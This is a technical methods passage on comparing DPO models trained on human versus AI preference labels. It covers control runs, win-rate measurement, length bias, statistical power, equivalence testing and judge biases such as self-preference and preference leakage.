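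Fine-tuning on chosen responses is a form of preference training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compared it with DPO in a set-up where the chosen responses stayed fixed and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. With responses from UltraFeedback, fine-tuning alone raised one benchmark score from 12.7 to 35.8, and DPO raised it to 37.6. If each arm were fine-tuned on the responses its own labeller chose, much of the labels' effect could therefore enter before DPO began. DPO would then use a different reference model in each arm, and nobody could tell which stage had caused the performance gap.

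The SFT data should come from a source that neither labeller has influenced. Galatolo and Beloucif used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. If the model also needs exposure to the response pairs, the experimenter can fine-tune it on both responses in every pair with equal weight, as *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) did for one of its comparison models. This uses no preference labels.

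### Beta, stopping point and seeds

Beta varies widely across published DPO studies, from 0.01 in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* to 0.05 for the hospital summaries, 0.1 in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) and 0.7 in one of the translation experiments with ties. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune beta for summarisation.

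The best beta depends on how noisy the labels are, so a value borrowed from earlier work may suit one arm better than the other. In at least one published comparison, tuning beta changed which arm came out ahead. Each arm should therefore have its own search for beta, with the same list of values, the same number of runs and the same choice of stopping points.

The measure used to choose settings in the search also needs to be fixed in advance, because different measures can favour different values of beta. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) tested a variant of DPO and found that its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, peaked at a beta of 0.3. Its results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, got worse as beta rose.

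Win rate over the SFT model on validation prompts, according to a judge unrelated to either labeller, is a better measure than validation loss. Validation loss can keep improving while the model's writing gets worse, and a loss on human labels would favour the human arm. If a program can check the task's answers, accuracy is better than win rate.

The hospital summary study shows why the AI labeller should not choose beta or the stopping point. Liu, Ni and colleagues used a verifier, a model that checks claims against patient records, to decide which summary in each training pair was better. DPO reduced the share of claims that the records contradicted from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with that verifier, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o. They also used the verifier to select beta and the stopping point. That is reasonable with a single labeller, but in a comparison of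 two it would favour the run trained on the verifier's labels.

Two of their precautions are worth copying. They selected a version of the model without using GPT-4o or the test data, and they rejected any version whose summaries were, on average, less than 95% as long as the original model's. Without the length rule, they could have selected a version that made fewer errors only because it wrote less.

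Two runs with different random seeds produce different models even on identical labels, because the seed affects details such as the order of the training pairs. For this reason, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports the mean and variance over several seeds, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained each of their models with three. Even small variation between seeds matters here, because the gap between human and AI labels may also be small. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points with three seeds per label source and about 0.9 with five.

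Using the same seeds in both arms makes the pairs arrive in the same order, which may cancel some of the random variation between runs. The final runs should use seeds that were not used in tuning, because the best tuning run scores well partly by luck.

### Four control runs

In the random-label control, a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as chosen. This measures how much a model changes simply from training on these texts. Galatolo and Beloucif compared random labels with those from a simple classifier that matched the human labels in HH-RLHF about 60% of the time. With Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, a Qwen 3 14B model trained on the classifier's labels beat its SFT model by 71% to 19%, with the rest ties. It beat a Qwen 3 14B model trained on random labels by only 48% to 43%, which suggests that the classifier's labels added little, even though the comparison with the SFT model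 alone would make them look excellent.

They also tried IPO, a method similar to DPO with a different loss. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, the models trained on random labels won all ten comparisons. A result like this suggests a fault in the training or the judging, and the experimenter should find that fault before comparing labellers. One possible cause is that random labels left the models near their starting point while informative labels moved them too far from it.

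A single run on randomly reassigned preferences may be unusually good or bad. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* used ten random reassignments for each setting in a related training method, and the real preferences improved the preference margin more than all ten did. If the real preferences were no better than random ones, they would have only a one in eleven chance of beating all ten.

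The random labels in a control run can also be weighted to match how often the AI labeller chose the longer response. If it did so in 65% of pairs, the experimenter can mark the longer response as chosen in a random 65% of pairs. If the model trained on AI labels does no better than this control, it has probably learned little from those labels beyond a preference for longer responses.

The reversed-label control swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of the human arm. The resulting model should be clearly worse than the SFT model. If it isn't, either the judge cannot detect the effect of training on these labels or the code has mixed up the chosen and rejected columns.

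Training only on the pairs where the human and AI labels agree makes the two arms identical, so one set of runs serves for both. If this model does as well as the human arm, the human labels on the disputed pairs added little. If it does better than both arms, the disputed pairs probably hurt training, as near-ties can. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the model also had less data.

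The most important control is a second human arm, trained on labels that different people give to the same pairs under the same rules. It shows how large a gap to expect when both labellers are human. If the second human arm scores three points below the first, an AI arm that also scores three points below the first is unremarkable.

The two human arms may well differ. Under the earlier assumptions, two independent majority votes of three people would disagree on about 23% of pairs, close to the 25% disagreement between a person and a language model in the running example. But the human disagreements would be mostly random, so they should push the trained model in a consistent direction less than a language model's bias would.

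### Where the labels came from

A dataset's reputation doesn't reliably show who labelled it. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues list it among datasets made by automatic methods. But Cai and Li describe it as a collection of human comparisons, and a student project used it as the human-labelled data in a comparison with synthetic preferences. The mistake did little harm to Cai and Li's work, because they took only the prompts and created their own labels, whereas the student project ended up comparing two sets of AI labels.

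Labels described as human can also involve a language model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators could consult search engines and leading AI assistants, provided that they made the final judgement themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call this human annotation, and it may well produce more accurate labels. But to compare people's unaided choices with a model's, researchers need to forbid such help and check that annotators aren't using it.

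AI labels can also depend on human ones. The language models in the same project were given similar pairs with human labels before they chose. Galatolo and Beloucif's classifier was trained on 500 labelled pairs and then labelled about 50,000 more. A reward model trained on human choices is another example. Labellers like these extend human labels by machine and should have a separate, third arm. Including them in the AI arm would credit AI feedback with what the labellers learned from people.

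The experimenter should record who or what made each choice, and the instructions and tools used. For a language model, the record should also include the exact version, prompt and date.

### A plan for 10,000 pairs

Suppose an SFT model writes two responses to each of 10,000 training prompts, with another 500 prompts set aside for validation and a separate set for the final test. Six people, divided at random into two groups of three, choose a response in each pair, which takes 60,000 human judgements. The AI labeller sees each pair in both orders, which takes 20,000 calls.

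| Arm | Training labels | Tuning runs | Final runs (one seed each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm | Majority of the first three people | 8 | 5 |
| AI arm | AI labeller, with a coin flip for inconsistent verdicts | 8 | 5 |
| Second human arm | Majority of the other three people | 8 | 5 |
| Random labels | Coin flips, drawn afresh for each run | 0 | 3 |
| Reversed labels | First human set, swapped | 0 | 3 |
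| Agreed pairs only | Pairs on which the first human set and the AI labeller agree (perhaps 7,500) | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **24** |

The eight tuning runs cover four values of beta (0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1) with two seeds each. Every run saves the model at regular intervals, so choosing a stopping point needs no extra training. The second human arm gets its own search so that the gap between the human arms includes chance variation from tuning, as the label gap does.

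The random, reversed and agreed-pairs runs use the human arm's settings. If the AI arm's best beta differs, three more random-label runs at that value bring the total to 51. The tuning runs also show the performance gap between human and AI labels at every beta tested, and the experimenter should publish all of these results so that readers can see whether the finding depends on one setting.

Half of the human judgements go into the second set of labels. A team that cannot afford the second set could start from MultiPref, which has about the right number of pairs and four human labels for each, two from experts and two from crowd workers. The team could draw two of the four labels at random for each pair and assign one to each human arm, but it would need a rule for ties, and the AI labeller would have to work from MultiPref's instructions. If computing time is short, one reversed-label run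 is enough to catch a coding error, and tuning can use only one seed per beta in all three arms.

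## How should the held-out win rate be measured?

Once training has produced one model from each arm, a judge compares their responses to each held-out prompt. The human arm's win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. The score $s_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the human arm's response, 0 if it prefers the AI arm's, and ½ for a tie. A win rate of 50% means that this judge finds no label gap. The gap may be only a few points wide, and careless choices about prompts, presentation order or length can shift the result by more than that.

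### Which prompts count as held out

A test prompt can be absent from the training data and still have a near-duplicate there. For example, "Compose a short autumn poem" is nearly the same request as "Write a poem about autumn". On such prompts, the win rate partly measures each arm's memorisation of labels. The experimenter should therefore search the SFT data and the preference pairs for close matches to each test prompt, by shared word sequences and by similarity of meaning, and drop the test prompts that have one.

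One long conversation can also supply several test entries, each a turn longer than the last. The responses to them will tend to win or lose together, so treating the entries as independent understates the standard error. Taking one entry per conversation avoids this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar example from the reading test DROP, whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large (1.34 points instead of 0.44).

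Some test prompts should come from outside the training distribution, because users will ask for things that the training data did not cover. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a widely used test set for *AlpacaFarm* with 805 instructions from five public sources: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They chose the mixture to resemble real requests to a public demo, and found that combining sources mattered for matching those requests. For two arms trained on HH-RLHF, only the 129 Anthropic prompts would resemble the training data. It is better to report the win rate on these separately from the win rate on the other 676, since a pooled rate depends on how many prompts of each kind are included.

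### Sampling the responses

Both arms need the same generation settings, including the maximum length, so that one arm's responses are not cut off more often than the other's. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares variants of DPO, used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1, and a limit of 4,096 new tokens for every model. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, so tightly at 0.1 that the output is nearly deterministic at any temperature.

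Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, unless users will run the model that way. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove.

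Drawing several responses per prompt and averaging their scores is safer. In another of Miller's examples, drawing two responses per question cut the variance by a third and drawing four cut it by half, but no number of responses could cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### Both orders, and ties as half a win

Judges, like labellers, can favour whichever response comes first. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared trios of models on the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions. On more than 96% of them, swapping the order of the responses changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. This happened much less often with GPT-4-Turbo. Showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders, rather than one random order, reduced circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over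 A) by 17% to 44%.

The judge should therefore see every pair of test responses in both orders, as the AI labeller did with the training pairs. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie and scores half a win. DPO training cannot use half a win because it needs a definite label, but here a coin flip would only add noise while giving the same win rate on average. The judge does not need a "tie" option of its own, and Xu and colleagues found that offering one worsened both position bias and inconsistent cycles.

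How ties are counted can change the win rate considerably. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used DPO on AI labels to make a very small model write more natural Chinese. The trained model won 18 comparisons against its starting model, lost 2 and tied 4. Its win rate is 83.3% if ties count as half a win and 90% if they are left out.

Counting ties as half a win also pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose the judge is consistent on half the prompts, and the human arm wins 60% of those. On the other half, the verdict depends on the order of the responses, so those prompts count as ties. The win rate is then 55%, and a less consistent judge would bring it closer to 50%. Because the win rate is 50% both when the models are equally good and when the judge cannot tell their responses apart, the experimenter should also publish the share of ties and the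 win rate on the remaining prompts.

### Controlling for length

Longer responses tend to win. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one dataset and up to 3 places on another. People show this tendency too, and the annotators behind one dataset in *JudgeSense* (2026) preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons.

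Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's length minus the baseline's on that prompt, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens the effect of length, so that an extra 1,000 words does not count ten times as much as an extra 100. The term $\theta$ captures the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\psi\gamma_x$ allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. After fitting, they remove the length term and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts to get the length-controlled win rate.

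The prompt-difficulty values $\gamma_x$ are estimated from a leaderboard of more than 120 models, and a comparison of two arms has no such data. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses a simpler two-term version, $\sigma(a + b\Delta)$, and reports $\sigma(a)$, the predicted win rate at equal length. If the fit gives $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.3$ per 100 words, and the human arm writes 80 words more on average, the human arm's raw win rate is about 57% but its length-controlled win rate is 51%.

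The correction removes much of the advantage of being wordy. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The raw win rate was 22.9% for concise answers and 64.3% for detailed ones, while the length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. With the correction, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena's users rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the increase fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

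Later work found weaknesses in the length-controlled win rate. The regression needs prompts on which each model gives the longer answer and prompts on which it gives the shorter one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. One of the paper's models wrote 1,883 characters more on average than before training, so the estimate at equal length may have been extrapolated from very few cases. The score can also still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the target length given to a single model moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

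The more serious problem is that length is often hard to separate from content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) concludes that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. If the model trained on human labels learned to include a worked example or a necessary warning, its responses will be longer, and the regression will attribute part of that improvement to length.

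Labels affect the win rate partly by changing the length of the model's answers. The raw win rate measures the labels' whole effect, while the length-controlled win rate excludes the part due to length. If readers want fuller answers, as Chatbot Arena's users did in conversation and on knowledge questions, length control removes a preference that the model correctly learned from the human labels. But if the judge rewards padding that readers would skip, the length-controlled win rate is closer to what readers would prefer.

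Whether to correct for length also depends on whether the prompt asks for a particular length. Qian's prompts asked for about 300 characters, but one DPO run produced a median of 75 after training on pairs in which the AI labeller had usually chosen the shorter response. A length correction could remove the penalty for failing to follow the prompt in this way.

A small test can show whether a judge rewards length itself. *Judging the Judges* uses some pairs in which one response is padded and others in which one is cut short. A judge that rewards only length picks the longer response in both kinds of pair, whereas a good judge picks the unpadded response in the first kind and the complete one in the second.

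The raw win rate should be the main result, because it measures what the experiment is meant to test. The length-controlled win rate and each arm's average response length should be reported with it. A third win rate can be calculated using only prompts where the two responses are about equally long. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses a limit of 25% either way. In one of its comparisons, the model with longer responses won on the raw rate and both adjusted rates with all three judges, so length alone was unlikely to explain the result. If the adjusted rates reverse the result, the conclusion depends on whether readers want the extra length.

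### Head-to-head or against a common baseline?

An experimenter can compare the two arms' responses directly, or compare each arm with a third model as a baseline and subtract one win rate from the other. Leaderboards use a common baseline because the number of direct comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. With only two arms, the baseline method needs twice as many comparisons as the direct method.

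Comparing models through a shared baseline wastes some of the prompts. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as baselines on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. Even the most informative baseline separated a pair of models on only 61% of prompts. They recommend comparing models directly when there are three or fewer.

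A head-to-head win rate of 50% could mean that both arms improved equally or that neither improved. Comparing each arm with the SFT model distinguishes these cases. This gives three direct comparisons among the three models, and the head-to-head is the main one.

Many studies publish only the scores against a baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one can convert them to an implied head-to-head win rate by turning each into odds, $O = w/(1-w)$:

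$$W_{\text{A beats B}} = \frac{O_A}{O_A + O_B}$$

In one published comparison of human and AI labels, the scores are 55.7% and 49.2%. The odds are 1.257 and 0.969, so the first arm should beat the second in $1.257/2.226$, or about 56.5%, of direct comparisons. For another pair of scores, 60.2% and 59.2%, the odds are 1.513 and 1.451, and the implied win rate is only 51%. When both scores are near 50%, the implied win rate exceeds 50% by about the difference between the scores.

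The conversion is approximate because judges' preferences do not follow the formula exactly. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

Averaging over prompts introduces another error, even if the formula holds on each prompt. Suppose arm A beats the baseline on 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, while arm B beats it on 80% and 5%. With equal numbers of each kind, the averages are 50% and 42.5%, which convert to a 57.5% win rate for A over B. Converting each kind separately and then averaging gives 69%. A converted figure can therefore make a real gap look much smaller than it is. It is useful for interpreting old results, but a new study should compare the two arms head-to-head.

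### How many prompts are enough?

Evaluators often set the power of a study at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. For a head-to-head, the number of decisive comparisons this takes is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,(W - 0.5)^2}$$

where $W$ is the true win rate on decisive prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, allowing for a gap in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

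| True win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 56.5% | 460 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough to detect a 55% win rate if hardly any end in ties. If a quarter end in ties, the experimenter needs about 1,040 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a smaller number, 617, for the same win rate because they use a one-sided test, which can detect a gap only in a direction chosen beforehand. Either kind of label could turn out better, so the two-sided number is the right one here.

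Near an even split, a win rate measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 100 prompts the margin is about 10 points either way, so an observed 55% is compatible with a true win rate from 45% to 65%. The margin falls to 4.4 points with 500 prompts, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 5,000.

### Analysing the results prompt by prompt

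Suppose that on 500 prompts the human arm wins 240, loses 200 and ties 60. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 54%. The standard deviation of the 500 scores is 0.467, so the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 49.9% to 58.1%.

The sign test leaves out the ties. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 240 to 200 about 6% of the time, so the result is not quite significant at the 5% level.

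Each prompt should count once, even though the judge compared the responses in both orders. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would narrow the confidence interval by about 30% without adding any information.

A head-to-head comparison is already paired because both arms respond to the same prompt. If a study compares each arm with a common baseline instead, the analyst should use the difference between the two arms' scores on each prompt. Prompts that are hard for one arm tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes this shared variation. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores are equally variable, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference compared with uncorrelated scores.

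The bootstrap is a more general way to get an interval. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, because the formula gives almost the same answer. The bootstrap is useful for the length-controlled win rate, where the program refits the regression on every draw. If several test entries come from one conversation, the program should draw whole conversations.

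Evaluations often skip these steps. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for paired and grouped intervals, reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that typical pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

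None of these intervals account for errors in the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample of human verdicts to estimate those errors, then corrects the win rate and its interval for them. In its tests on Chatbot Arena, the uncorrected verdicts could put models in the wrong order.

### Variation between training runs

An interval computed over prompts shows how the win rate between two particular models might change with other prompts. The win rate might also change if the experimenter trained both arms again, and the interval doesn't include that variation. A general claim about human and AI labels has to account for both.

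If, as before, each arm's win rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, the head-to-head win rate between one run from each arm has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for a single pair of runs should then be about 5.2 points, rather than the 3.1 from prompt sampling alone. More prompts would reduce it only a little, because training variation alone contributes 4.2 points. Averaging five pairs of runs on the same 1,000 prompts reduces the margin to about 3.6 points or less.

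A two-level bootstrap includes both sources of variation. The experimenter matches the runs by seed, so that the human arm's first run meets the AI arm's first run, and so on. The scores form a table with five rows, one for each pair of runs, and one column for each prompt. The program then does the following:

1. Draw five rows at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw as many columns as there are prompts, also allowing repeats, and use the same columns for every row drawn.
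3. Average the scores in the selected cells.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Using the same columns for every row matters because all the runs responded to the same prompts. If the program drew new prompts for each row, it would treat 1,000 prompts as though they were 5,000.

Five runs are few for this method. If most of the variation comes from training, the interval can be more than a third too narrow, because five runs seldom cover the full range of training outcomes. The experimenter should also publish the five separate win rates, so that readers can see if, for example, the human arm wins by four points in one run and loses by two in another.

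Training variation also means that very small gaps take many training runs to detect. The 19,600 comparisons in the table are enough to show that one particular model beats another 51% of the time, but showing that one kind of label produces a 51% win rate would take about 35 runs per arm under these assumptions, even with unlimited prompts.

### How to show that there is no gap

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Qian compared a model trained on 240 AI-labelled pairs with one trained on 89. The model trained on more pairs had a win rate of 47.9%, and Qian concluded that 89 pairs were already close to saturation on this measure. But the test had only 24 comparisons from eight prompts, and the interval ran from 28.3% to 67.6%, so the extra data could have made the model much better or much worse.

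To support a claim of "no gap", the experimenter chooses a margin before seeing the results, for example 3 points either side of 50%. The claim stands only if the whole confidence interval for the win rate lies between 47% and 53%. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. They often use a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% error rate, so a 95% interval is slightly stricter.

| Decisive comparisons | Win rate | 95% interval over prompts | Conclusion with a 3-point margin |
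|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 42% to 62% | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 55% | 51.9% to 58.1% | The human arm is better, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 3,000 | 50.5% | 48.7% to 52.3% | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 20,000 | 51.5% | 50.8% to 52.2% | The human arm is better, but by less than the margin |

In the last row the gap is statistically significant and also too small to matter by the chosen standard.

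The margin should reflect a difference that would change a decision. A developer who could save most of the labelling budget might accept a loss of 3 points, while even 1 point might be too much for a medical assistant. The gap between two human arms is another guide, because it would be odd to require AI labels to match one group of people more closely than another group does. That gap is uncertain, so the experimenter should estimate it and fix the margin before comparing either human arm with the AI arm.

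A poor judge can make two unequal arms look equivalent by producing ties, so the test also needs evidence that the judge can detect a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with two checks on the evaluator. In the null test, the evaluator compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. In the positive control, it compares conditions known to differ. For a comparison of labels, the reversed-label run can serve as the positive control.

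Showing that the two arms are equivalent takes more data than most published comparisons have. Even if the arms are exactly equal, an experiment needs about 2,900 decisive comparisons for an 80% chance that the 95% interval fits inside a 3-point margin, before allowing for training variation. With the variation assumed above, five runs per arm would not be enough with any number of prompts, but about 13 runs per arm and 5,000 prompts would be. With a 5-point margin, five runs per arm and roughly 1,700 prompts are enough, so equality within 5 points is about the strongest claim of equality that an experiment of the size planned earlier can support.

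## What does a second judge add, and when must it be human?

A win rate can be precise and still be biased. If the model that labelled the AI arm's training pairs also judges the two arms, DPO has already trained the AI arm to produce responses that judge rates highly.

Suppose a judge's choices depend partly on quality that any careful reader would recognise and partly on the judge's own taste. Suppose also that the two arms are equally good, but the AI arm's responses suit the labeller's taste well enough to add 0.24 to its log-odds of winning. With the labeller as judge, the AI arm wins $\sigma(0.24)$, or 56%, of the comparisons. With a judge who doesn't share that taste, it would win 50%. Testing on more prompts would only make the 56% estimate more precise.

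A reward model trained on the human labels is biased towards the human arm in the same way, because it has learned the same people's choices, including their mistakes. If those people liked long answers, the human arm will produce long answers and the reward model will score them highly.

In Qian's experiment on Chinese prose, the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the DPO pairs and judged the result. It had chosen the shorter response in 68% of the usable pairs. The trained model that won 83.3% of comparisons wrote a median of 151 characters, compared with 237 for its starting model. Some of that win rate may come from the judge's preference for shorter responses. The win rate was 76.5% on the 16 comparisons where the lengths were within 100 characters of each other. Qian's human evaluations were too small to determine whether readers shared the judge's preferences.

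It is reasonable for one model to supply both the preference labels and the final verdicts when its preferences are the target by definition. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b for both because the study tests how well training can reach a fixed target. This justification does not apply to a comparison of human and AI labels, where the target itself is in dispute.

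### Self-preference and preference leakage

Many model judges favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained the effect.

Other studies find that models can be biased for or against their own answers. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct such judges, reports that on Arena-Hard questions some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

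Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from answer quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25. They measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer by another model over an equally good one.

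LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time and the comparison answer 43% of the time, a bias of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer less often than the comparison answer, 19% against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly marked them down, and three showed no significant bias. These figures depend on the two models that set the scores, since a judge that disagreed with them about quality would also look biased. Having the strongly biased judges compare accuracy, clarity and three other qualities separately, then taking the majority verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

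A judge may favour a model trained on its data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect. In a comparison of labels, it is more relevant than a judge's preference for its own writing, which the judge rarely sees because both arms start from the same SFT model.

In their main experiment, Li, Sun and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these student models with each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, using the teachers as judges.

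The leakage score is the difference between a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge and its average win rate across the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The published score is the average of the two students' scores.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, perhaps because those two have similar tastes. Further tests used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

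| How the judge was related to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's fine-tuning answers | 23.6% |
| A model from the same series wrote them (GPT-4o wrote, GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| An earlier series from the same company judged (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled the student's DPO pairs | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a comparison of labels. Li, Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, then trained them with DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled. If the two students were equally good, a score of 5.2% would mean each won about 52.6% of comparisons when its own labeller was the judge and 47.4% when the other labeller was. A judge related to neither would presumably give about 50%, so using a student's own labeller as judge would inflate its win rate by two or three percentage points.

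This is far less leakage than fine-tuning produced, which is another reason not to let the AI labeller write any of the responses. It is still about as large as the 3-point equivalence margin used earlier. The result comes from one pair of students and from models released in 2024, and the score differed between the two tests (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval). Li, Sun and colleagues did not report DPO results for judges that were merely in the labeller's family. If leakage fell in the same proportion as for fine-tuning, a judge from the same series would have a score of about 2%, which most studies could not detect.

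The judges did not need to recognise their students to favour them. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students, they scored at or barely above chance, although a small text classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the taste that judge and student share is in the text itself, and hiding the arms' names from the judge does not remove this bias.

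### Agreement with people can hide a bias

Experimenters usually defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Rafailov and colleagues showed this for GPT-4 in their human study. When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, it agreed with people 70% of the time with a plain prompt and 67% of the time with one that mentioned conciseness, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other.

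The plain prompt had the higher agreement rate but gave a less accurate win rate for DPO. Its figure was 11 points below the human judges', while the concise prompt's was 4 points below.

The direction of the disagreements explains this. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 and people disagreed on 30% of comparisons. For their win rates to differ by 11 points, people must have chosen DPO while GPT-4 chose PPO in roughly 20.5% of comparisons, and the reverse in 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the split was about 18.5% to 14.5%, so more of the disagreements cancelled out. An experimenter checking a judge should therefore measure both how often it agrees with people and how close its win rate is to theirs on the same responses.

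Agreement between judges also depends on how much the two models differ in quality. When one was a PPO model sampled at a high temperature, which made its summaries much worse, GPT-4 and people agreed about 85% of the time, and two people agreed 87% of the time. Two models trained on the same pairs will usually be much closer in quality, so a high agreement rate from an easier comparison does not apply to them.

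Newer judges are better on some pairs but not all. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, they matched the reference labels only 71% of the time, not far above the 65% for five small open models. Some of those misses may be due to faults in the dataset's labels, which Buyl and colleagues found often went against written principles.

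People have checked a model judge in at least one comparison of label sources. Galatolo and Beloucif ran a small human evaluation of their HH-RLHF models. For DPO, it ranked the three sources in the same order as their model judge, with the original labels first, then the classifier's, then random ones. That supports using a model judge to find large differences, but a gap of two or three points is harder to detect.

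### Crossing labellers with judges

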